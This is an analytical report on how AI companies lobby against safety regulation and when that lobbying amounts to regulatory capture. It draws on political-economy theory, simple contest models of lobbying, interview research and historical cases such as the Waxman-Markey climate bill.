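# Industry counter-lobbying and regulatory capture as risks of AI safety campaigns

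## What counter-lobbying and regulatory capture are

Campaigns for safety rules on artificial intelligence (AI) usually meet organised opposition from the companies that would have to follow those rules. The European Union's AI Act is an early case. In 2023, negotiators were settling the Act's requirements for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots. Cédric O, a former high-level French official and known critic of the technology industry, lobbied for a provision exempting Mistral, the French startup he co-founded. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites two policy experts who independently described this case. It also includes accounts of industry attempts to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. The Act passed in 2024 with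 duties for general-purpose models still in it, though many open-source models received lighter ones.

Some people would call that episode regulatory capture, and others would call it a company's fair objection to a draft law. Who is right depends on what "capture" means, and people use the word loosely.

### Lobbying, counter-lobbying and capture

Lobbying is trying to persuade lawmakers or officials directly, through meetings, hearings, letters and drafts. Counter-lobbying is lobbying, advertising or election spending in response to someone else's campaign for regulation. For example, a chip maker is lobbying when it asks for a tax credit, and counter-lobbying when it hires a firm to stop a bill that safety advocates proposed. A safety campaign is an organised effort by advocates, researchers, funders or companies to get binding rules on the risks of AI. These campaigns usually target frontier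 developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

Industry does most of the lobbying on AI. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. One of their interviewees said that 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with industry.

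Such figures measure effort, not regulatory capture, which is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from an industry's influence on those who make or enforce the rules. Wei and colleagues insist on both the harm and the influence. If a legislature writes a bad law without any help from companies, that is a policy failure but not capture. Nor is it capture if companies talk a legislature out of a clause that would have done more harm than good. Companies often know things that lawmakers need. A former congressional staffer told the researchers about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials who had once worked against cybercrime. Their testimony mixed useful expertise with points that suited the exchange.

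Regulatory capture takes two opposing forms. Weakening capture leaves rules absent, diluted or unenforced, while entrenching capture makes rules burdensome in a way that protects established firms from competitors. An accusation of capture is hard to assess unless the accuser specifies which form they mean, because evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding standard of proof for accusations of capture. The accuser should give an account of the public interest that evidence could in principle overturn, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Showing only that the industry had a motive or that it benefited is not enough.

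In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national regulator of American railroads, because the commission would eventually adopt the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened early.

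By that standard, the Mistral case is clearly counter-lobbying, since the company's intent and action are on record. Capture is unproven because open-source models bring benefits as well as risks, and nobody has settled whether lighter duties for them leave Europeans worse off.

### Why a few companies can out-organise millions of people

Most later explanations of why a handful of firms so often prevail in a democracy start from the one the economist Mancur Olson gave in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that a large group will not necessarily act on a common interest, even if every member is rational and agrees on the goal. People had previously assumed that groups act on their interests just as individuals do. But each member benefits from a new law whether or not they helped to win it, and their own contribution is too small to decide the outcome, so each leaves the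 work to others.

The larger a group is, the less reason each member has to act alone for the common good. Olson notes in a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), that a member who does so keeps a tenth of the gain in a group of ten, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI safety rule would cost five developers $200 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion and the industry would lose $1 billion, so the rule would be well worth having. Yet any one developer would profit from spending $100 million to defeat it, even if the other four paid nothing. No citizen would have reason to spend more than $10 to save it, which is too little to affect the outcome.

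Olson found the pattern in the membership of American trade associations. Of 421 associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. But business as a whole is a large group, and has the same trouble organising as any other large group. The National Association of Manufacturers claimed to represent all of American industry, but about 5 per cent of its members supplied half its money, and it regularly failed to stop laws it opposed. On Olson's account, an industry is strongest on narrow questions that matter greatly to it and to few others, and much weaker on questions that divide the country.

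Olson argued that large groups sometimes organise because they offer selective incentives, benefits that only paying members receive, such as insurance or a professional journal. By that logic, American environmental groups should have withered after the first Earth Day in 1970, but several grew large. The Sierra Club went from 180,000 members in 1980 to more than 550,000 about a decade later. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), the political scientist R. Shep Melnick credits early grants from wealthy foundations, members who gave because they believed in the cause, and leaders who could make voters angry at short notice. He calls Olson's model "seriously incomplete" rather than wrong. That seems fair, since the model explains why campaigns for the general public are hard to start better than it explains what happens once somebody has paid to start one.

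### Where an AI safety rule fits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson turned this reasoning into a scheme for predicting what kind of fight a proposal will cause. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he first explored it in his earlier book *Political Organizations* and developed it in 1980, after sending students into government agencies to test theories he thought misguided, especially capture theory. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's book, explains that the scheme is based on who bears the burden of a policy and who gains from it. Three of the examples below follow the Stanford business school teaching notes *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), and the state pension is a standard textbook case.

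| | Benefits fall on a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics: organised sides fight each other (telecommunications rules) | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must rouse the public against an organised opponent (closing a tax loophole) |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics: the few who gain meet little resistance (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics: broad opinion decides (a state pension) |

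A rule that makes frontier developers test their models for dangerous abilities seems to belong in the top right. A few companies would pay, and everybody would benefit from a lower chance of serious harm, but in amounts nobody can see. Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because such a law needs a legislator, campaigner or journalist to act as a political entrepreneur and make an indifferent public care. Melnick's model is Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate. Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer, and legislators learned to fear the label even though he never organised consumers in large numbers.

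AI rules do not stay in that category, however. DeLong cites the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will fall. With AI that uncertainty is large, and both sides have reason to exploit it. An opponent who persuades legislators that a bill would burden every startup and university laboratory makes it look like a bad bargain for many instead of a burden on a few. The benefits may also be less diffuse than they look. If compliance is cheap for a large developer and ruinous for a small one, the large developer gains too. The coalition behind the rule may then include both of the groups that the economist Bruce Yandle called bootleggers, who profit from a rule, and Baptists, who believe in it.

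Wilson distrusted any single theory of regulatory politics, which he thought would be about as useful as a single explanation for all disease.

### From Stigler's claim to weakening capture

The economist George Stigler made the theory that Wilson set out to test famous in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation for itself, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Earlier economists had mostly treated regulation as a remedy for market failures. Stigler acknowledged exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but held that the same theory could explain them.

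In Stigler's account, the state has a power to compel that no company has, and an industry can use that power to seek cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, or official price-fixing. Cash is the least attractive of these, because newcomers will enter the industry to share it. As an example of a barrier to entry, Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. Politicians supply such favours because parties need votes and money, and a compact industry can deliver both. On this last point, Stigler was drawing on Olson (ProMarket, 2021).

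Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted strict limits because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. Comparing 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mainly ran long hauls and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In a second test, on when states began to license barbers, lawyers and other occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and Stigler conceded that the results were "not robust".

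That is thin support for a claim about regulation in general, and later readers have narrowed the claim. A critic writing in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version of the insight, held by Sam Peltzman, an economist who built on Stigler's work. In this version, a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs a great deal, which an established drug company can afford far more easily than a small one. Carrigan and Coglianese observe, in a chapter on *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in Stigler's article.

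Stigler described entrenching capture, in which an industry seeks more regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss argued that in the plausible cases of recent decades, companies had mostly sought fewer rules, softer rules, or rules that nobody enforced. They called this "corrosive capture", which this report calls weakening capture. They suggested that it might be the more common form because every firm in an industry gains from lower compliance costs, so all of them can unite behind deregulation. A barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others, which makes it harder for them to stay united.

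Two of Carpenter and Moss's qualifications bear on AI. First, capture comes in degrees. Under what they call strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely different one, while under weak capture the rule still does some good, but less than it should. In the same book's conclusion, they suspect that strong capture is far less common, so even a well-founded charge of capture is rarely a reason to have no rule at all. Second, they think deregulation backed by voters is less likely to count as capture than deregulation that an agency carries out by itself. Most fights over AI safety so far have been over bills in legislatures, which makes them harder to classify than the textbook cases of agencies and the industries they supervised.

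### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to apply these ideas to AI. In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, including one with a group. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people or teams from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, three European experts and one British expert. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

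They sorted industry influence into direct and indirect channels. Through direct channels, companies influence policymakers without an intermediary. They can take part in the policy process, by attending meetings and hearings or by obstructing procedure. They can shape officials' incentives through donations or by hiring them (the "revolving door"). They can also control what policymakers know, or benefit from "cultural capture", in which officials defer to industry people whom they admire or know socially. Indirect channels work through others whom policymakers listen to: academics, journalists, private auditors and standards bodies, or the public. Wei showed each interviewee a table of these channels and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

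| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet, brief and lobby policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote research and researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or selectively release facts | 9 |
| Status | Trade on technical prestige and fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and outlets | 7 |
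| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to officials | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt the process | 1 |
| Information overload | Flood officials with submissions | 1 |

The examples behind the top rows are mostly undramatic. Under agenda-setting, interviewees described companies telling lawmakers that regulation would make America lose an "arms race" with China, or steering them towards rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the models themselves. The former staffer said companies like to fight over technical details, and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Advocacy included private dinners as well as formal meetings. Academic capture could be as simple as a university lab needing a company's computers to study large models. Several developers that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private, according to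 press reports cited in the paper.

Most of the experts feared that this influence would lead to rules that were too weak, or to no rules. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One, a think-tank executive, said that developers had no market position to defend because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other, an economist, thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. In public argument about AI at the time, the more common charge was that incumbents wanted regulation to keep out competitors, as in Stigler's theory.

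Most interviewees also did not think that American AI policy was already captured, though they worried about the amount of industry influence. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture while the debate is still going on. One reason for caution is that the experts they interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal was nearly as common. The first half of the definition is very hard to apply without some agreement on what the public interest is.

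The study is good evidence of what informed outsiders noticed but weaker evidence of what changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewer had supplied the list of channels. A channel that came up in 15 interviews may still have changed fewer laws than one that came up in four. The study also excluded influence that might have helped the public.

Some of the answers are out of date. In early 2024 nobody was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU, so the experts had little to say about enforcement. The EU's duties for such models began to apply in August 2025, and California and New York have since passed laws on frontier developers. California's law came a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Companies can now weaken rules by getting officials to apply them more leniently, which was barely possible before.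 The think-tank executive's reason for dismissing entrenching capture no longer holds either, because the leading developers now earn billions of dollars a year and have positions to defend. Donations, which came up in only four interviews, would surely rank higher today. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), with more than $100 million behind it.

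### Who is who

The main American frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, do not act as a bloc. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backs Leading the Future, which opposes candidates who favour strict state rules on AI. Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. In both cases a company with money at stake is trying to shape the rules that will govern it, and the two-part definition applies to both.

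Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI startups, is the most prominent opponent of AI regulation among investors. In 2023 it announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One of Wei's interviewees said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Trade associations lobby for many companies at once, which lets a member oppose a bill without using its own name. TechNet, whose members include large technology firms, spent $25 million on advertisements about the good uses of AI.

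The groups on the other side include the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a youth-led organisation. They have few paying members and rely on a small number of wealthy donors, much as Olson's theory predicts for a cause whose benefits go to everyone. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, so the safety movement's funders and the industry's owners overlap more than either side's publicity suggests.

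## Why and when a threatened industry organises

Companies fight only some of the proposals to regulate them, because lobbying takes money and managers' attention, and most bills fail even without opposition. How much opposition a safety campaign meets therefore depends on how likely companies think the rule is to pass, what they expect it to cost them, and whether they expect rivals to share the expense of fighting it. Political scientists have debated since the early 1950s when people organise against a threat, and economists have since built simple models of the decision. These models help to distinguish cases where counter-lobbying slows a campaign down from cases where it leaves the cause worse off than if nobody had campaigned.

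### From disturbance to lobby

In 1951 David Truman proposed what other political scientists call disturbance theory. *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker, 1983) summarises the theory as follows. Groups form more or less spontaneously when an economic or political change upsets people who share an interest. These people discover their shared interest by talking to one another, and if they care enough they found an association. The new association upsets other people, who organise in turn, and this continues until the system settles down. On this account, a safety campaign would lead the industry to form a lobby, which could then prompt others to organise.

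The obvious objection to Truman's theory is Olson's point that people leave the work of organising to others. Walker's survey of 564 national associations in 1980 and 1981 fits that objection: almost 80 per cent recruited mainly from one profession or industry, and barely 20 per cent were open to citizens in general. A handful of large companies has much less of this problem, so Truman's theory describes industries better than the public.

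It explains little about timing, however, because companies face constant disturbances to their business and ignore most of them. In *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg named three conditions that favour an organised countermovement: the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and that group can find political allies. Their main examples were citizens' movements, such as the two sides of the American abortion conflict, but the conditions also apply to companies.

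A campaign can go on for years before an industry organises against it, because the industry responds to the campaign's chances of success as well as to the threat it poses. A demand for mandatory safety tests threatens AI developers' interests just as much when nobody is listening as when a legislature takes it up, but it is more likely to succeed once a legislature is involved. Leading the Future, for example, appeared only after SB 1047 had reached the California governor's desk.

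Before a threatened industry has a working lobby, its managers have to notice the threat, estimate its cost, agree with their rivals to act together, and commit money and staff. American business did all of this in the 1970s, in response to consumer and environmental laws. If an industry doesn't respond to a campaign, its managers may have stalled at one of these steps.

A company can easily miss a policy proposal that threatens it. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues through Washington and found that many were visible only to specialists. A company that already pays people to watch Congress will hear about a bill long before a company that doesn't.

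Estimating the cost is hard because policy tends to stay the same for years and then change a lot. Baumgartner and colleagues saw policy change within four years on 40 of the issues they studied, and on 27 of those the change was substantial. One was the amount of sulphur allowed in petrol, which the Environmental Protection Agency cut by 90 per cent at the end of the Clinton administration. Refineries needed expensive new equipment, and observers expected many small ones in the West to go bankrupt. A change that large is a serious risk to a company even when it is unlikely.

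The sulphur rule also shows how hard it can be for companies to agree. Car makers sided with environmentalists, because cleaner petrol would reduce emissions more than redesigned engines would, and the refiners lost. Even a lobby as large as the US Chamber of Commerce has this trouble. Its members are of every size and from many industries, so it can take a strong position only on questions that affect nearly all of them, such as health-care costs or workplace safety. Those questions also mobilise unions and consumer groups.

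### When both sides can spend

The economist Gordon Tullock modelled contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. For a safety bill, suppose the campaigners spend x and the industry spends y. The bill then passes with probability

x / (x + y).

*Inside the West Wing* (2022) models lobbying as a contest between a government and interest groups. It derives the formula without assuming bribery, from a situation in which both sides produce evidence and an arbiter who sees it imperfectly picks the winner.

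Suppose the bill would cost the industry 100, in millions of dollars. The industry wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending on lobbying, which together come to 100x/(x + y) + y. Another unit of lobbying is worth buying as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than one unit. The industry therefore stops where (x + y)² = 100x, which makes its best reply

y = 10√x − x.

The bill's chance of passing is then √x/10.

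| Campaigners spend | Industry's best reply | Chance of passage | Chance if industry had stayed at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 16 | 20% | 31% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 74% |
| 49 | 21 | 70% | 84% |

In this model, the industry's counter-lobbying takes away much of what the campaigners would otherwise have gained, so they must quadruple their spending to double the bill's chance of passing. But counter-lobbying never makes extra campaign spending hurt the bill, because its chance, √x/10, rises whenever spending x rises, as it does in each row of the table.

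As the campaigners spend more, the industry's spending rises to a peak of 25, when each side is equally likely to win. It then falls, because the campaigners are now more likely to win and another dollar of lobbying does less to change the odds. If the campaigners spent 100, the industry would spend nothing. A campaign should therefore expect the most opposition when the odds are closest to even, which may be well before the campaign is at its strongest.

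The model so far takes the campaigners' budget, x, as given. If they instead choose x as carefully as the industry chooses y, the bill's chance of passing equals their share of the two sides' combined stakes. If the public would gain 300 from the bill and could act as one body against the industry's 100, the bill would have a 75 per cent chance. Suppose instead that most people leave the work to others, and that the few who pay for the campaign value the bill at 25. They will spend 4, the industry will spend 16, and the bill will have a 20 per cent chance. A related result in *Inside the West Wing* is that society would want its government to have enough political capital to win every such contest, but Olson's problem makes that capital hard to provide.

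The model leaves out a lot. It treats the industry as a single company, gives a campaigner's dollar the same force as a lobbyist's, and assumes that getting started costs nothing. A bill either passes or fails, and cannot pass in a weaker form.

The word "never" also depends on the formula. Hirshleifer pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that success may depend on the difference between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio, and follow an S-shaped curve. In that case, an industry with enough at stake does best to match every extra dollar the campaigners spend. The campaigners then gain nothing until the fight costs the industry more than defeating the bill is worth. The industry then stops fighting, and the bill's chance of passing jumps.

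### When organising has a fixed cost

A company that has never lobbied has to hire people, learn the issue, find allies and persuade its rivals to contribute before it has any influence, so it can't buy influence in small amounts. Suppose the industry must either spend 20 on opposition, which halves the bill's chance of passing, or spend nothing. The bill would still cost the industry 100 if it passed.

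If the chance of passage without opposition is q, staying out costs the industry 100q on average and opposing costs 50q + 20. Opposing therefore costs less only if q is above 40 per cent.

| Chance without opposition | Industry's expected cost if it stays out | Industry's expected cost if it opposes | What it does | Final chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 35 | Stays out | 30% |
| 50% | 50 | 45 | Opposes | 25% |
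| 60% | 60 | 50 | Opposes | 30% |
| 80% | 80 | 60 | Opposes | 40% |

A campaign can backfire here. If it raises the bill's chance of passing from 30 to 50 per cent, the industry organises and cuts that chance to 25 per cent. Once the industry organises, the bill is better off than at the start only if the campaign has raised its chance above 60 per cent. A campaign that reaches 80 per cent ends at 40 per cent, the same chance it would have had by stopping at the threshold.

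The threshold above which opposition is worthwhile falls as the bill's cost to the industry rises. It is 20 per cent if the bill would cost the industry 200, and 80 per cent if it would cost 50.

The same calculation shows why agreement among rivals matters so much. If the industry consists of five equal firms, each would lose 20. No firm would pay for the opposition alone, because it costs 20 and halving even a certain loss would save the firm only 10. If the five split the cost at 4 each, all of them gain by fighting any bill with more than a 40 per cent chance of passing.

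The model's weak point is the halving, which is an invented figure. A campaign backfires only if the opposition it provokes lowers the bill's chance by more than the campaign raised it, so backfiring would be much rarer if the lobby were less effective. The model also assumes that the industry knows the bill's chance exactly and that campaigners don't respond to the lobbying. Real companies have to guess, and may organise against a bill that would have failed anyway or fail to organise against one that is about to pass.

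The model also covers only one bill, whereas a lobby usually outlives the fight that created it. Suppose the companies keep their staff and alliances, so that opposing the next bill costs 5 instead of 20. The threshold for opposing it falls to 10 per cent. The industry would once have ignored a bill with a 30 per cent chance of passing, but now it opposes the bill and cuts that chance to 15 per cent. The first campaign's mistake may therefore harm campaigners on a quite different issue. A far-sighted industry would also count this future protection as a benefit of spending the first 20, and would organise sooner than the one-bill calculation implies.

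There is good evidence that lobbies last. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2014) studied American firms from 1998 to 2006. Few firms lobbied, those that did were mostly large, and a firm that lobbied in one year tended to lobby in the next. This could just mean that some firms always have reasons to lobby, but the paper also used a natural experiment. Legislation on the number of H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreign workers, expired, and many firms suddenly had a reason to lobby on immigration. Those that did were mainly firms already lobbying about something else. How strongly they responded depended on how much visas mattered to their business, not on how much they had lobbied before. This is what one would expect if the main cost of lobbying is getting started.

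LSE's *The largest firms do the most lobbying and rarely stop* (2015), a summary of the same research, adds that the difficulty of lobbying directly may help explain why general business groups like the Chamber of Commerce exist. This suggests that the fixed cost of lobbying on AI bills falls very unevenly across companies. Google and Meta had lobbyists in Washington long before anyone proposed rules for frontier developers, while a startup has to build a lobbying operation from scratch or join an association.

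Campaign groups can also last if they have the money. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* compares 26 American gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns. The gun rights groups had steadier revenue, so they kept growing for longer and depended less on being in the news. A safety campaign whose donors lose interest after one bill may therefore close while its industry opponents keep lobbying.

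### The Waxman-Markey climate bill

The Waxman-Markey bill is the best case for testing these models against actual lobbying spending. It aimed to bring American greenhouse gas emissions 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020, by capping them and letting companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed it in the summer of 2009, but Senate Democrats gave up on it a year later, a few votes short. According to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, about 14 per cent of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010.

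In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure what that money did. Lobbying records show how much a company spent, but not whether it stood to gain or lose, and a company may say it supports a bill while working against it. Meng and Rode therefore used market prices to infer each company's stake. While Congress was considering the bill, people could bet on its chances in a prediction market, where the price of a bet reflects how likely traders think an event is. Meng and Rode looked at how each company's share price moved when the price of that bet changed. If a company's shares tended to fall as the bill became more likely, investors expected the company to lose from it. For example, a 1 per cent fall in response to a 10-percentage-point rise in the bill's chance implies that passage would take about 10 per cent off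 the company's value.

They then compared these estimates with lobbying records and found that companies with more at stake had spent more, whether expecting to gain or to lose. Finally, they fitted a model of lobbying as a contest and found that the expected losers had lobbied more effectively.

EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reports that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 per cent to 42 per cent, even though the expected winners outspent the losers. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, lists Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the expected losers, and General Electric and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric among the expected winners. The $60 billion in the headline is 13 per cent of $467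 billion, which earlier research had estimated as the worldwide cost of the bill's failure.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, this is a stronger case for weakening capture than most, because it estimates both the harm and the industry's share of the blame. Both figures need care. The 13 points come from a model, since nobody can observe the same bill without lobbyists. They are also the net effect of lobbying on both sides, so opponents alone must have lowered the bill's chances by more than 13 points. Among the bill's other troubles, Meng lists the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost the Democrats their filibuster-proof majority, President Obama's decision to put health care first, and the rise of the Tea Party. With a starting chance of 55 per cent, the bill could easily have failed without any lobbying against it.

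Tullock's simple formula gives both sides' money equal force, which was wrong for this bill. Counting each industry dollar twice in the earlier example lowers the chance of passage from 50 to about 35 per cent when the campaigners spend 25. Spending more still helps the campaigners, but it helps them less. Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss that the losers may have been better at organising together, at finding out what the bill would do to them, or at lobbying on related issues, but they did not have the data to say which.

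The amounts are also far smaller than the contest model predicts. Meng estimated in an earlier paper, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, that the bill would have cut the value of listed companies by $150 billion. In the model, an industry facing an even contest spends a quarter of its stake, which would be more than $37 billion. The actual total for both sides was about half of one per cent of the stake, and advertising and donations would add far too little to close the gap. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears on Rode's page at the University of Chicago, put the average return on lobbying over the bill above 400 per cent. But emLab, Meng's research group in Santa Barbara, reports diminishing returns for both winners and losers, so companies may have spent so little because the last dollar earned much less than the average one.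 Free riding among the companies could also explain the low spending.

The estimate is mildly good news for campaigners under the fixed-cost model, because lobbying reduced Waxman-Markey's chance of becoming law by about a quarter rather than half. If that were typical, a campaign that provoked opposition could still come out ahead by raising a bill's chance from 30 per cent to more than about 39 per cent, before counting the effect of the opposition. But General Electric and others lobbied for Waxman-Markey, which offset some of the opposition, so a safety bill with no corporate supporters could do worse.

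### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Baumgartner and colleagues chose their issues at random because one famous bill is a poor guide to ordinary politics. They drew organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, with the most active the most likely to be picked, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had worked on. The answers ranged from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, worked out who was on each side, and followed every issue for four years.

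Policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, and on 58 after four. Telephone companies, for example, campaigned unsuccessfully to abolish a 3 per cent tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. They had money, the support of consumer groups and no organised opponent, and only two members of the House voted against abolition. But the Senate had other priorities, the session ended, and by the next one the budget surplus had gone.

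Money predicted the winner poorly. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 per cent of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 per cent. Overall, Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

Lobbying can work even if an industry loses more often when it spends more, because what matters is its spending relative to the other side's. In the Tullock example, spending alone determines the odds, by construction. Yet the industry wins 90 per cent of the time when it spends 9 and only 30 per cent when it spends 21, because it spends heavily when it is in trouble. Anyone who looked only at the industry's budget would think that lobbying hurt it.

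On that measure, most of the 98 issues were fairly even, though 16 had only one side. Issues with large resources for change tended to have large resources against it too, with a correlation of about 0.4. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that people often mobilise to defend existing policy only when a challenge has a reasonable chance of success, the same logic as in the fixed-cost model.

The correlation does not prove that one side mobilises because the other does, since an important issue will attract rich groups on both sides even if neither pays attention to its opponents. The interviews give some support to the idea that groups react to each other. Before the vote on permanent trade relations with China, for example, each side called in its allies once it was clear there would be a major fight. But a sample of issues from one period cannot show how much opposition there would have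 been without the campaign.

Only 19 issues had a large gap in resources. When the defenders of existing policy were much richer, they kept it in six cases out of seven. When the challengers were much richer, they won some change in five out of twelve. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that, other things equal, moving from well behind their opponents in resources to well ahead raises defenders' chance of keeping policy unchanged for two years from 76 to 94 per cent, and challengers' chance of getting at least a modest change from 17 to 32 per cent. After four years the advantage was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers.

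These figures probably understate the influence of money. The researchers measured groups' overall resources, such as assets, staff and total lobbying budgets, rather than what they spent on each issue. The sample also leaves out issues that no lobbyist worked on. And existing policy reflects earlier lobbying, so a rich industry may look unsuccessful when it has only failed to add to what it won years ago.

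Yackee (2010), reviewing the book, wanted more on what does determine policy change. The clearest factor in the book is the president. Defenders of existing policy had an 88 per cent chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and 29 per cent when it was. No advantage in money had nearly as large an effect. This supports Meyer and Staggenborg's point about allies and suggests that an industry would do well to start by lobbying the White House.

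An industry can still defeat new rules after campaigners win an administration's support. American unions spent years asking for rules to protect workers from physical strain, and the Clinton administration issued a sweeping set after the election of November 2000. Business groups were furious, and the Republican Congress revoked the rules shortly after George W. Bush took office, before they had taken effect.

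## How American business organised against the consumer and environmental movements

Between 1966 and 1972, the US Congress passed laws on car safety, air pollution, water pollution and safety at work. Business groups did badly in most of those fights. By the end of the decade they were defeating new proposals that most Americans supported in polls, and they had built a lobby in Washington that still exists. This is the best-documented case of a successful campaign followed by lasting opposition.

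### Rules that applied to everyone

Older regulation usually set one company or industry against another, as when strict limits on truck weights helped the railroads. The historian Benjamin Waterhouse, interviewed for Endeavors' *Lobbying America* (2014), argues that the consumer and environmental laws instead protected the public as a whole. If the government bans the pesticide DDT, for example, business bears the cost and no rival company necessarily gains. Waterhouse thinks these laws united large and small companies across industries as nothing had before.

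The workplace safety law of 1970 covered employers in every sector. According to *Liberalism at Work*, a history of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the law, companies with little else in common found they all wanted to contain it. The banker David Rockefeller told other executives that the public now saw consumerism as the individual against "business—all business".

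Companies with a shared opponent can still leave the work of fighting it to others. The Business Roundtable, founded in 1972, avoided this problem by recruiting only the heads of the largest corporations. It has about 200 members, few enough that the others would notice if one did nothing.

### Building a permanent lobby

The most famous call for American business to organise was *The Powell Memorandum* (1971), which the corporate lawyer Lewis Powell wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce a few months before he joined the Supreme Court. In passages quoted in the Breakthrough Institute's *Raiding Progress*, Powell complained that politicians were stampeding to support almost any bill about consumers or the environment, and called Ralph Nader perhaps "the single most effective antagonist of American business". He wanted companies to pay for scholarship and publicity in defence of free enterprise.

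The memorandum, like Olney's letter about the railroads, is mainly evidence of what one lawyer wanted, although later writers often treat it as the start of the whole mobilisation. Business leaders were still divided for several years afterwards. Waterhouse's *Reviving the Voice of Business* uses the archives of employers' associations to trace an argument that ran from 1970 to 1975. Some executives wanted to meet the campaigners' demands part of the way, but they lost to those who held that a company's only social duty was to make profits and create jobs.

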